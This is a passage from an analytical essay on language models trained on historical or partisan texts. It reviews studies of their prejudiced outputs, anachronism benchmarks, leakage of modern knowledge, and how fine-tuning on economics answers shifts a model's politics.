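A neutral opening gave very different results. After "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model generated a report that a lieutenant-colonel's widow had given birth to a son in London, followed by announcements of an exhibition about Napoleon and a rally of Austrian millers. Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts, of which only 320 (12%) mentioned any national, ethnic or religious group, then read 32 of those 320 by hand and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for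 the rest, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, though with only three cases the true figure could easily be a third of that or more than double.

This is some evidence against trolling. A troll seeks out sensitive subjects, whereas Wieszcz-XIX mostly wrote about births and exhibitions until a prompt brought up the "Jewish question". Still, the evidence depends on what counts as prejudice. Kocur gave five modern language models the same written definition of prejudice and had them classify about 300 of the continuations. The share labeled prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%, depending on the model.

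To study views of empire, Grigorian and Yaghoobian looked at word associations instead of answers. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to have similar lists. They mapped fifty words connected with civilisation and empire, using a method that tries to keep words with similar lists close together. In TimeCapsule, "progress" was near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In BERT, an older model trained on modern texts, it was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". They take this as a sign that Victorian writers equated progress with imperial rule.

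That may be right, but the map doesn't show whether the authors approved of an idea or criticized it. An author who denounced the claim that conquest brings progress would use the same words together as an author who made it. The two models differ in design as well as date. A better test would be to have TimeCapsule continue the openings of many passages about India and count how many continuations justify British rule.

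The same collection shows how a model can be biased about women without insulting them. In TimeCapsule's training text, "he", "him" and "his" appear 218 million times, and "she" and "her" 44 million times. A model that learns to predict this text will tend to write doctors, members of parliament and factory owners as men, even if nothing in the text argues that women should not do these jobs.

Researchers studying more recent fiction found a similar pattern. They assembled BookPAGE, a collection of 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019, and fine-tuned separate models on the novels of each decade. The share of responses that showed women as leaders rose from 8% for the 1950s model to 22% for the 2010s model. These are not fully period models, because they had already learned from modern text before fine-tuning. But the comparison between decades shows how much a few dozen novels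 can change what a model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the novelists believed. A novelist who gave every company a male boss in 1955 may have approved of this, or may have been describing the companies they knew.

Some wrong answers have nothing to do with prejudice and are sensible guesses from the training texts. Wieszcz-XIX dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It put Poland's entry into the European Union in 1669, apparently taking it for a union between royal houses, and the fiercest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising in 1830–31, when there was a different uprising in Warsaw.

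TimeCapsule's continuation for "computer", which described an enlarged right lung full of pus, is harder to interpret. Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest a chain of associations from calculation to statistics of births and deaths, and from there to lung disease. That is possible, but the word may also have been unfamiliar to the model, which then produced medical text because medical works make up 7% of its documents. Such an answer could be noise, and so could an offensive answer on a subject that the training text hardly covers.

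### Can a model flout a norm it has never met?

Grigorian and Yaghoobian write that TimeCapsule does not pretend to be ignorant of aeroplanes, because it cannot know about them. The same reasoning can be applied to moral norms:

1. To provoke people by breaking a norm, a speaker needs some idea of the norm and of how those people will react.
2. A period model's training text ends before today's norms took hold, so its personas have no idea of them.
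3. Therefore, when a period model's answer offends today's readers, the persona isn't trying to provoke them.

The first step fits Munro's account, in which trolls need to know what will upset the target. Someone who breaks a taboo without knowing it exists isn't trolling.

The second step is weaker, because many of today's norms are old. By 1913 campaigners had argued for women's suffrage for decades, and members of parliament had made speeches on both sides. A model trained on those speeches has been exposed to both the view that women are men's equals and opponents' mockery of the people who held it. Its training data doesn't include texts from a society in which nearly everyone agrees with the suffragists. If the model continues a taunt that an opponent aimed at suffragists in 1910, the taunt will annoy a modern reader for much the same reasons it annoyed the suffragists.

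The argument works better for norms that few people publicly challenged at the time. Before 1913, for example, very few authors openly defended homosexuality in English print, so an author who condemned it was usually agreeing with readers. If a period model condemned it, the remark would therefore most likely be conventional, even if it shocks readers now.

Modern help with conversational training also weakens the second step. Claude judged talkie's replies during this training, so the persona has had indirect contact with the habits of the 2020s. If this contact affected the persona's opinions at all, it probably made them more polite, because Claude doesn't normally favour bigoted answers. It seems unlikely to have taught talkie to shock people. But talkie's makers can no longer argue, as the builders of a pure base model can, that leakage is the only way the present could have influenced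 its answers.

The user can also bring today's norms into the conversation. If talkie gives a racist answer and the user replies that almost everyone now finds this view offensive, that norm becomes part of the text that the model continues. The next reply might come from a persona who apologises, or from one who enjoys the user's anger and repeats the insult. The argument from ignorance therefore applies much better to the first reply than to later ones.

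The people who use the model know today's norms. According to Polay and colleagues, users in one Reddit discussion repeatedly prompted talkie to predict Hitler's rise. A user who asks a model from 1930 about Hitler or about Black professors, and then posts the reply, may well be trolling, even if the persona is sincere.

### Satire, polemic and hoaxes in old print

Even where the argument succeeds, it rules out only provocation aimed at present-day readers. People before 1931 also wrote to provoke their contemporaries, and those texts can end up in the training data.

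Satire is the clearest case. In *A Modest Proposal*, published in 1729, Jonathan Swift calmly recommended that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and worked out the costs and benefits. He was attacking the callousness of people who wrote about the poor in that way. The essay falls within the dates of TypewriterLM's texts, and most of its sentences look much like those of a sincere economic pamphlet. A model that learns to predict both may not learn that Swift's essay was satire.

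Hoaxes can mislead in the opposite direction. In 1863 two journalists at a New York newspaper that opposed Abraham Lincoln anonymously published *Miscegenation*, a pamphlet in favour of marriage between Black and white Americans. They posed as Lincoln supporters, hoping the public would be outraged and blame his party. This was trolling by the previous section's definitions, since they faked sincerity to cause anger. But the opinion they faked is now respectable, so if a period model praised interracial marriage, a modern reader would probably take the answer as the view of an enlightened minority, when it could partly come from a hoax.

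Polemic is more common than either, and more often sincere. An antisemitic columnist in Galicia may have believed every word about tavern-keepers, exaggerated for effect, or written what sold newspapers. Wieszcz-XIX's continuation would look the same in each case. Munro distinguishes trolls from sneering politicians who want people to believe them. Under that distinction, most polemic probably counts as belief rather than trolling.

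Direct evidence shows that these models learn comic writing too. When Kocur gave the smaller model the neutral opening about news from Warsaw, it generated a report of an arrest, a passage on charitable donations and then the start of a humour column. In the joke, an officer stabs the narrator, wags his tail and shouts something. The joke is poor, but the model had learned that newspapers print such columns a few lines below the news.

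Readers can tell from the heading "HUMOUR" how to take an article, but that heading can be lost in training. Wieszcz-XIX processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 470 Polish words, so the later part of a long comic article may be separated from its heading. Scanning errors make this worse. Kocur tried to correct twenty sample passages by hand and gave up on nine because the software had mixed up the lines of neighbouring columns or cut sentences short. In a newspaper, mixed-up columns could insert part of a joke into a report.

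It's hard to say how much all this matters. Grigorian and Yaghoobian sort TimeCapsule's documents into fifteen categories, with none for satire or humour. But 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and much of the rest is medical, religious or historical writing, most of which was presumably meant seriously. When two scholars tried to tell TimeCapsule's passages from real Victorian prose, one accepted a passage about a country parish as genuine because it was "boring as hell". This suggests that provocation isn't the model's usual style, but the prompt hadn't asked for anything exciting, so it doesn't show how the model writes about a contentious subject.

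A researcher could test whether a base model learned a hostile remark as a joke or as a sincere belief by giving it the same opening sentence under different headings. If the model often produces a hostile remark about suffragettes under the title of a comic paper, but rarely in a sermon or a private letter, it probably learned the remark as a joke. If the remark is just as common in the sermon, many authors probably meant it.

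### Why the builders keep the prejudice in

Most of these builders chose not to remove offensive views, either from the texts or by further training, mainly because they want to study the past. Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this "archival honesty". They argue that a model that refuses to produce racist or imperialist text is useless for research on the history of racism and empire, and that correcting it would falsify the record. Kocur makes a similar argument and adds that prejudiced output is evidence that the model has learned what its sources were like. Liu's model also reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

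The makers of talkie also chose not to train it to avoid offensive answers, describing such training as putting their thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the makers had already tipped the scale when they chose the texts. This is a fair criticism of archival honesty in general. Keeping every prejudice in a collection is honest about the collection, but libraries didn't keep everything people wrote, and many people never wrote anything. The five-to-one ratio of male to female pronouns in TimeCapsule's texts reflects Victorian print rather than the Victorian population, about half of which was female.

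Another reason to keep the prejudice is its effect on people today. Yakura and colleagues studied the common belief that people used to be more moral, which surveys give little reason to accept. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, then asked them to predict whether their model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the other group, those who had talked to talkie became less inclined to think of the past as more moral. A version of talkie without its period's attitudes would presumably have had less of this effect. But talkie is also smaller and clumsier than GPT-5.5, so the different periods of their training texts may not explain the whole result. Yakura and colleagues also caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed.

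Even builders who want to keep the prejudice disagree about who should have access to it. Kocur released Wieszcz-XIX with a content warning and recommends that nobody offer it to the public as an interactive system without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is. The Ranke-4B team plans to control access to sensitive material, and Luo and colleagues promise warnings and safeguards in future releases. talkie's makers opened their chatbot to everyone and added a filter later. Polay and colleagues think its label, "potentially inappropriate", is the wrong warning. They would rather tell users that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past.

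## How closely period models match the people of the period

People who ask talkie about votes for women may want to know what the public thought in 1930. Göttlich and colleagues encourage this kind of use, arguing that a period model reproduces the beliefs and uncertainties of its time more reliably than a modern model does. Almost nobody alive can check this from memory, so researchers compare the models' output with what people wrote at the time.

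### Early tests for anachronism

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model could pass for a writer of about 1910. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A program trained to guess when a text was written dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained twenty period examples. GPT-1914, a very small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text whose estimated dates almost exactly matched those of genuine period prose, although the text made less sense.

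Text from a modern model fine-tuned on period passages also passed the dating program's test, but it often failed to fool expert readers. They saw four answers to the same question, one from a period book and three from models, and had to pick the genuine one. They chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Random guessing would have picked each answer 25% of the time.

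Judging an answer on its own was harder. Three experts sorted answers into plausible and implausible for 1914, disagreed on about a fifth of them, and often had to look things up first. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Similarly, readers can see that talkie's answer about the Black professor is racist, but few know whether a typical author of 1930 would have put it more mildly.

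### Chronologic

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. They drew books at random from Harvard's digitised collection and dropped famous authors, whose work commercial models might have memorised. They then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

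The test has 866 questions, each with a description of who should be answering. About two-fifths ask for a missing phrase or sentence. Nearly a third ask for new writing, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel or a 1903 Theosophical magazine's account of the soul after death. The rest cover facts and reasoning, and some are trick questions. For example, a model answering as a 1924 radio handbook should decline to explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which didn't exist until the 1940s.

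The researchers scored the models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, they computed the probability a model assigned to the real period answer and to each of several wrong ones, then checked which was highest. The model didn't write any text. They could use this method only with models whose parameters are public.

The base model of talkie did best by this measure, giving the real answer the highest probability on 39.5% of the missing-text questions and 24.9% of the writing questions. The makers of talkie also trained a model with the same design on modern web pages, and it did so on 18.2% and 13.6%. The difference almost certainly comes from the training text.

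Much of this lead is probably due to style. A medical textbook of 1888 explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", where a modern model writes of a "primary driver". Such small differences add up over a long answer, and a model trained on web pages may assign a higher probability to the modern wording than to the genuine one. The result is therefore good evidence that talkie has learned how people wrote, but weaker evidence that it has learned what they thought. The scores are also low. Each question came with three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would be right about one time in eight to one time in four.

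With the other method, the models write their own answers. For 520 of the simpler questions, a Claude model compared each answer with the real one, without being told which was which, and passed it if it was at least as good. For the other 346, including all the writing questions, a newer Claude model compared each answer with every real and wrong answer in turn. The researchers converted the wins and losses into a strength θ, much like a chess rating:

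P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

An answer one point stronger than another should win 73% of their comparisons. The researchers then set the scale so that an average genuine passage scores 90 out of 100.

One question was what an American army engineer would say in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer was reasonable but ended by suggesting that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". It scored only 16, probably because an engineer in 1861 couldn't be so sure that rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones.

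| Model | Missing text | New writing | Facts and reasoning | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 30 years too late |
| talkie, chatbot | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13 years too late |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79 years too late |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 7 years too late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4 years too late |

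The commercial models are far ahead here, partly because the task rewards skills that have little to do with the past. The chatbot version of talkie is poor at following the instructions for filling a gap in a paragraph, so its score of 6.3 doesn't mean that it contains less information about the nineteenth century than GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions well and can reason at length before it answers. But a good answer shows only that a model can produce one suitable passage, not how common the opinion in that passage was. Estimating that would require well-calibrated probabilities, and Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is good enough yet.

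The scoring seems reasonably sound. Six people compared 90 pairs of model answers, with two judging each pair. They agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the automatic ranking 69% of the time. Many of the pairs were deliberately close, but informed readers still often differ about which answer suits a period better.

The dating errors also show how quickly the 2025 findings went out of date. GPT-4o still sounded about 79 years too modern, while GPT-6 Astra was off by only four years on average. The newer models tend to exaggerate instead. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and their women are too pious. Underwood and colleagues call this caricature, and it especially affects the ways the past differs from present-day norms. A commercial chatbot playing a Victorian may therefore be more bigoted than most Victorians were in print.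 Exaggerating for effect in this way is closer to trolling than anything a base model does, although the aim is presumably to satisfy the user's request rather than to upset anyone.

They also suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reason about how the past differed from the present, rather than models kept from learning about the present. That seems plausible given the scores, but such models would also have the knowledge of today's norms that a troll needs.

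### Two answers about Macaulay

Thomas Babington Macaulay was a British politician who wrote a famous memorandum in 1835 in favour of English-language education in India. One of Chronologic's questions is how central Macaulay was to the rise of Western education there, in the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu argued that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, and pointed out that the Hindu College opened long before Macaulay's memorandum.

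One of the wrong answers comes from the colonial government's 1882 education commission, whose report held that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale" in favour of English. This passage and Basu's are both genuine and fall within the dates of talkie's training text. If a model gave the commission's answer when asked what people thought in that period, it would accurately reflect the views of colonial officials but not Basu's. The answer counts as wrong in Chronologic only because the question names Basu.

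The same applies to the question about the Black professor. W. E. B. Du Bois, himself a Black professor, published widely before 1931 and would have answered very differently from talkie. If the user doesn't specify a speaker, whose voice the answer takes depends on the model.

Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the descriptions of the speakers shuffled, so that it answered for the wrong person or publication. Its score for new writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that the model uses the descriptions. But it kept about four-fifths of its score, so much of that score must come from general competence and period style rather than the views of a particular group.

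### Modern models and changing opinions

Documents can't show how many people held an opinion, and regular opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, after talkie's cutoff. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used more recent surveys to test whether modern models can follow a change in public opinion. It assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results, each covering the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, estimated what percentage of people had chosen each answer in each year.

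Saha and colleagues measure change in survey answers by adding up the percentages along the answer scale and comparing the running totals. For example, surveys asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good way to govern. From 1996 to 2018, the share answering "very good" rose from 1.0% to 13.1%, the share answering at least "fairly good" from 6.8% to 39.0%, and the share answering anything short of "very bad" from 29.9% to 61.2%. These rises of 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points average about 25 points, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saha and colleagues count a change of 0.20 or more as very strong. They measure the error in a model's estimate the same way, and count the estimate as accurate if the error is no more than 0.10.

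Before testing for change, the researchers dropped the quarter of questions on which each model's knowledge of a country seemed weakest. In the remaining pairs, the models were accurate for both years 54% to 80% of the time where opinion had barely moved, and 10% to 20% of the time where it had changed very strongly. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. They typically captured 26% to 40% of a very strong change, so a shift like the one in Bangladesh would appear as 0.07 to 0.10. Those figures exclude the 10% to 33% of cases in which a model gave identical estimates for both years.

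In 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had changed, both estimates were closest to the same year's survey, as if the model were slightly adjusting a single picture of each country for the date. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the best match less than half the time. A chatbot that attributes harsh views on abortion or women's work to a country may therefore be repeating what people there said in a survey twenty years ago.

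Accuracy also varied by topic and region. On questions about democracy, it fell from 71% when opinion was stable to 17% after strong changes, while the models did better on family life. In one of the two survey programmes, accuracy after strong changes was 35% for pairs from Western countries, but only 16% for pairs from the Middle East and North Africa or from South and Southeast Asia.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reached much the same result with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The study placed 40 countries on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to self-expression. The models put most countries near their latest surveyed position, but their placements lagged by several years. They also rarely reproduced a country's change of direction. The two studies share some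 survey data, so they aren't fully independent, but the agreement across ten different models is unlikely to be an accident.

These results seem to contradict those in Chronologic, where modern models caricatured the past by making it too different from the present instead of too similar. The difference may be because a model imitating Victorian prose can draw on many parodies and costume dramas, while there are few parodies of Canada in 1999. In both cases, asking a modern model about the past can give a wrong idea of how much people have changed.

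Nobody has run the equivalent test on a period model, because there are no surveys to test it against. Training a model on old text doesn't make it distinguish between decades. Res Obscura reports that when asked for the current American president, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another time it named James Buchanan and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him, which would make the year about 1860.

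### From surviving texts to beliefs

Even a model that matched its training text perfectly could misrepresent the people of the period, because some groups published much more than others. When Res Obscura asked 70 copies of talkie for their profession, age and home, the answers overwhelmingly described men, many of them living in London. They included physicians, journalists and a "Gentleman". Farm labourers and domestic servants were far more numerous in the nineteenth century, but few of them published anything.

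Göttlich and colleagues are optimistic about these models, but they cite Ahmad's warning that uneven archives and the dominance of English may lead the models to reproduce colonial hierarchies. Basu's history survived, and Harvard's collection includes books like it, but a villager in Bengal who disliked both Macaulay and the Hindu College probably left no written record.

Training, and the way a model picks its answers, can also hide disagreement that survives in the training text. Suppose that 60 of the 100 writers in a collection oppose votes for women and 40 support them. A base model that has learned this well, and picks its words by chance, will oppose the reform in about 60 of 100 fresh conversations. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will oppose the reform in all 100, and users will never see the supporters' view. Post-training can have a similar effect by rewarding one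 kind of reply. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens cite research by James Bisbee and colleagues, who compared model-written survey answers with real ones and found that the model underrepresented minority opinions.

The hardest step is inferring how people thought from the texts they left. In 2024 the social psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using models trained on historical texts as stand-ins for people who can no longer take part in experiments. Varnum gave the main argument for this in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* Researchers had used ChatGPT to simulate the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the simulated results correlated at about 0.9 with the real ones. If models trained on modern writing capture so much of modern psychology, models trained on Roman or Viking writing might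 capture some of how Romans or Vikings thought.

Varnum accepts that surviving texts come mostly from the educated elite, and suggests that researchers could adjust the models' answers using what they know about how social class affects people today, or check the answers against other historical records. Checking against records is much safer, because class may have affected opinions quite differently in 1850, and an adjustment based on people living now would add present-day class differences to the answers.

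The correlation of 0.9 is impressive, but researchers could calculate it only because they had the real participants' answers. It also concerns modern people, large numbers of whom constantly write about themselves. Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. Res Obscura similarly argues that a model can only invent Lincoln's private reasoning about emancipation.

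Poibeau's position seems right as a default. Historians draw careful conclusions about beliefs from texts, but they use information that a model's answer leaves out, such as who wrote a letter, to whom, and what the writer stood to gain. When a model has been trained on thousands of letters, its user can't check these things for a given reply.

### How the present gets in

Leakage is a different kind of error, in which later facts or attitudes enter a period model by mistake. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several laws from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. According to *Introducing talkie*, the released model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training texts are supposed to stop at the end of 1930.

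The makers' filter, which looked for telltale phrases, missed some later documents. Such documents can include books catalogued with the wrong date and modern editions of old novels with new introductions. Luo and colleagues traced some of the leakage in their 1913 model to long-running periodicals, whose later volumes could get through because the series had begun before the cutoff.

The newest text-recognition programs contain language models, and talkie's makers found that these sometimes inserted modern facts into scans of old pages. They therefore used older software, which makes many more spelling mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Some automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

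Leaked facts are easy to recognise, unlike leaked attitudes. If a model's training data includes documents about the division of Germany, those documents may well also contain postwar opinions about race.

Post-training is the other way modern attitudes can enter a period model. As the previous section described, a Claude model rated how well talkie followed instructions. The ratings weren't about politics, but if Claude tends to rate balanced replies higher, talkie would learn to give them, though no one intended it.

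Chronologic offers some evidence about the size of the effect, because it includes talkie before and after post-training. Claude's influence doesn't seem to have modernised the style. The chatbot's writing missed the requested date by 13 years on average, against 30 for the base model, probably because the chatbot was better at following instructions about the date. When Underwood and colleagues measured likelihood instead, accuracy on missing text fell only slightly after post-training, from 39.5% to 37.4%. Accuracy on facts and reasoning fell from 44.0% to 25.1%, so post-training clearly affected more than talkie's style.

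None of these figures measures opinions. A direct test would be to take real passages for and against women's suffrage and compare the probabilities that talkie gives them before and after post-training. If post-training made the passages in favour relatively more probable, the chatbot would be a poorer guide to 1930 than the base model. The makers hope eventually to use their own period models as judges, which would remove Claude from the process. The users would still be modern, though, and as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens point out, there are no authentic conversations between someone from 1914 and someone from the twenty-first century for a model to learn from.

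### What a model can be faithful to

Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims. Roughly, these are claims about the surviving documents, about how people argued in a particular setting, and about what people in general believed. Each needs different evidence, and a model can be faithful in one sense but not another.

Fidelity to surviving print is the easiest kind to check. Researchers can hold back some period texts from training and measure how much probability the model assigns them. The talkie base model does better at this than any other model in Chronologic, though still not well. If the model often produces arguments against women's suffrage, that is reasonable evidence that such arguments were common in the books and newspapers it was trained on.

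To test how faithfully a model represents a named group, a researcher has to choose the group first and then collect what its members wrote. Members of Parliament who spoke against women's suffrage would be a good choice, since their speeches survive almost in full. Chronologic comes closest to this kind of test, and the best models score about 72 on it, while genuine passages average 90. Researchers could use a model that passed to learn how those members argued in public, but not whether they meant what they said.

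Showing that a model matches a population requires evidence about the views of people who never published. For most questions before the 1930s, no such evidence exists. Referendums are a partial exception. For example, New York's voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage in 1915 and approved it in 1917. A model that matched those voters would have to reproduce both results, and talkie is unlikely to do so because it can confuse 1930 with 1860. ChronoCulture shows that models can be far off even for countries with decades of surveys.

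Talkie's answer about the Black professor may well be faithful to a large body of surviving print. Comparing it with the writings of a narrower group, such as white authors who defended segregated schools, might show that it is faithful to them too. We can't infer from it what share of white parents in 1930 would have said the same, and it certainly doesn't represent the views of Black parents.

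## What models trained on one party's texts say

It is easier to check a model against a political party's supporters than against the people of 1930, because supporters answer surveys and many post their opinions in public. For example, a researcher can compare the answers of a model trained on conservative writing with what conservatives say.

Unlike pure period models, the party-trained models in most of the experiments below started as existing models, which researchers then trained further on partisan text. They had already learned from writing by both parties, including each party's jokes and complaints about the other. When such a model gives a conservative answer, it may be imitating the conservatives in the new text or repeating a stereotype it learned earlier, partly from people who dislike conservatives. The less partisan text the researchers add, the more the answer depends on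 the earlier training.

### Millions of posts and articles

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, collected six bodies of text of similar size, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and one each from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit discussion groups. They further trained two small, older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each body of text separately. Then they gave the models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

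Most of the models moved in the expected direction, but not far. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 points after training on news. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved the score from 2.97 to −3.03. Feng and colleagues worried that someone could make a model extremely partisan by adding more text and repeating the training, but when they tried this with RoBERTa, its scores stayed well short of the ends of the scale. They had also removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, so the training text was less hostile than Reddit itself.

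Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical sets of labelled examples to detect hate speech and false news. The versions trained on left-leaning text were generally better at spotting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were generally better at spotting hatred of white people. These gaps were only a point or two, and there were exceptions. The right-leaning Reddit version, for example, was the worst of the four at spotting hatred of men. With false news, each side's models were stricter about the other side's outlets, a double standard also found in real partisans. Nobody had asked the models for an opinion, so the result is hard to explain as a performance for an audience.

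For CommunityLM, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on tweets by American liberals and another on tweets by conservatives, then used the models to study each side's attitudes to politicians and social groups. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, reused these tweets, 4.7 million from each side, to fine-tune a single Llama 2 model that could write for either side on request. They then compared its output with real tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, and with tweets by members of Congress.

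To compare positions, they sorted the tweets on each issue into negative, neutral and positive. They measured the mismatch between the model and real partisans with a standard formula:

D = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

Here P(c) is the share of the model's tweets in category c, and Q(c) is the same share for real tweets. D is 0 if the shares are identical. For example, suppose 80% of the model's conservative tweets oppose lockdowns, 10% are neutral and 10% support them, while the real shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. D is then about 0.09.

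On mask mandates, fine-tuning reduced D from 0.16 to 0.03 for liberals and from 0.10 to 0.01 for conservatives. Across all topics, though, the original Llama 2 generally matched real positions more closely than the fine-tuned version. He and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was better at capturing partisans' emotions and moral language. Fine-tuning on millions of tweets therefore seems to have taught the model how partisans sound more reliably than what they support, and a reader who judged it by its tone would overestimate how accurately it reproduces their positions.

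Timing may be part of the reason. The training tweets end in April 2020, while the COVID-19 tweets used for comparison continue until November 2021. The model had to either predict each party's reaction to vaccines from tweets written before those vaccines existed, or rely on what Llama 2, released in 2023, had already learned about the dispute.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) used less text but found a larger effect. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into two models, using about 7 million tokens of text for each. LeftWingGPT was trained on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and excerpts from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on magazines such as *National Review* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. On 11 political questionnaires, each model's answers shifted clearly towards its intended side.

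However, Rozado also added synthetic text to the articles and books by having GPT-3.5 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to political questions. RightWingGPT therefore learned partly from writers such as Sowell and partly from GPT-3.5's imitation of conservatives. Its questionnaire scores don't show how much each source contributed. Training one version only on the human writing and another only on the synthetic answers would show whether the two versions give the same answers.

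### Two hundred economics answers

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had a Claude model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced short answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. To the question of what a government should tax, for example, the right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital do a lot of economic damage, and the left-leaning answer was that the richest people own most of the capital. The instructions required dry academic prose and banned parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

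Graham and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on one set of answers at a time and asked it about other subjects. A second model rated each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on the right-leaning economics answers lowered the average rating by 0.186, and training on the left-leaning ones raised it by 0.168. The affected subjects included criminal justice, the environment, medicine and cultural taste. Ratings barely changed on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded human resources consultant, had about 90% of the effect of training on the left-leaning economics answers. A company could therefore change its chatbot's politics unintentionally by fine-tuning it on answers about another subject.

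Fine-tuning a model on texts about capital taxes can change its answers about prisons because people's opinions are correlated. Americans who want lower taxes on capital are more likely to want longer prison sentences, although neither opinion implies the other. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write like one type of author, it also makes the model more likely to express that author's other opinions.

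Many weak hints can add up to a strong conclusion about the author. Suppose each economics answer is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a progressive, and the model starts with even odds. After 200 independent answers, the odds favouring a conservative are 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million to one. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and answers from one source aren't independent. But the calculation shows why answers that each look almost neutral can together have a clear political effect.

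The balanced answers complicate the result for the right. They also moved GPT-4.1 rightwards, and on the Political Compass they moved it slightly further than the right-leaning answers did:

| Training answers | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | +1.38 | −5.95 |
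| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |

When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's smaller Gemma 3, the balanced answers again had the larger effect (−0.060, compared with −0.039). GPT-4.1 starts well to the left, so any text that discusses costs and incentives in a dry tone may move it towards the centre. Some of the apparent conservatism probably comes from this. The shift to the left is more convincing, because the balanced answers moved the model in the opposite direction.

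A Claude model wrote the economics answers, so they could reflect a chatbot's stereotype of each school, as Rozado's synthetic text could. To check this, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers written by people. They used 147 from the websites of three right-leaning think tanks (the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute) and, separately, 92 from two left-leaning ones. The average rating moved by −0.07 after training on the right-leaning text and by +0.11 after training on the left-leaning text, so the effect doesn't depend on synthetic text.

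The think-tank models also gave some answers that the think tanks would not have published. On prompts meant to draw out extreme views, the share of very extreme replies rose from 0.4% to 24.7% for the right-leaning model and to 5.1% for the left-leaning one. The right-leaning sources were dry explanations of tax and economic policy. The think tanks behind them also disagree on other subjects, such as immigration, which the libertarian Cato has long wanted to increase and Heritage wants to restrict. The extreme replies must therefore come mostly from GPT-4.1's earlier training, including whatever it learned about the kind of person who defends low taxes.

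### Bird names and a biography

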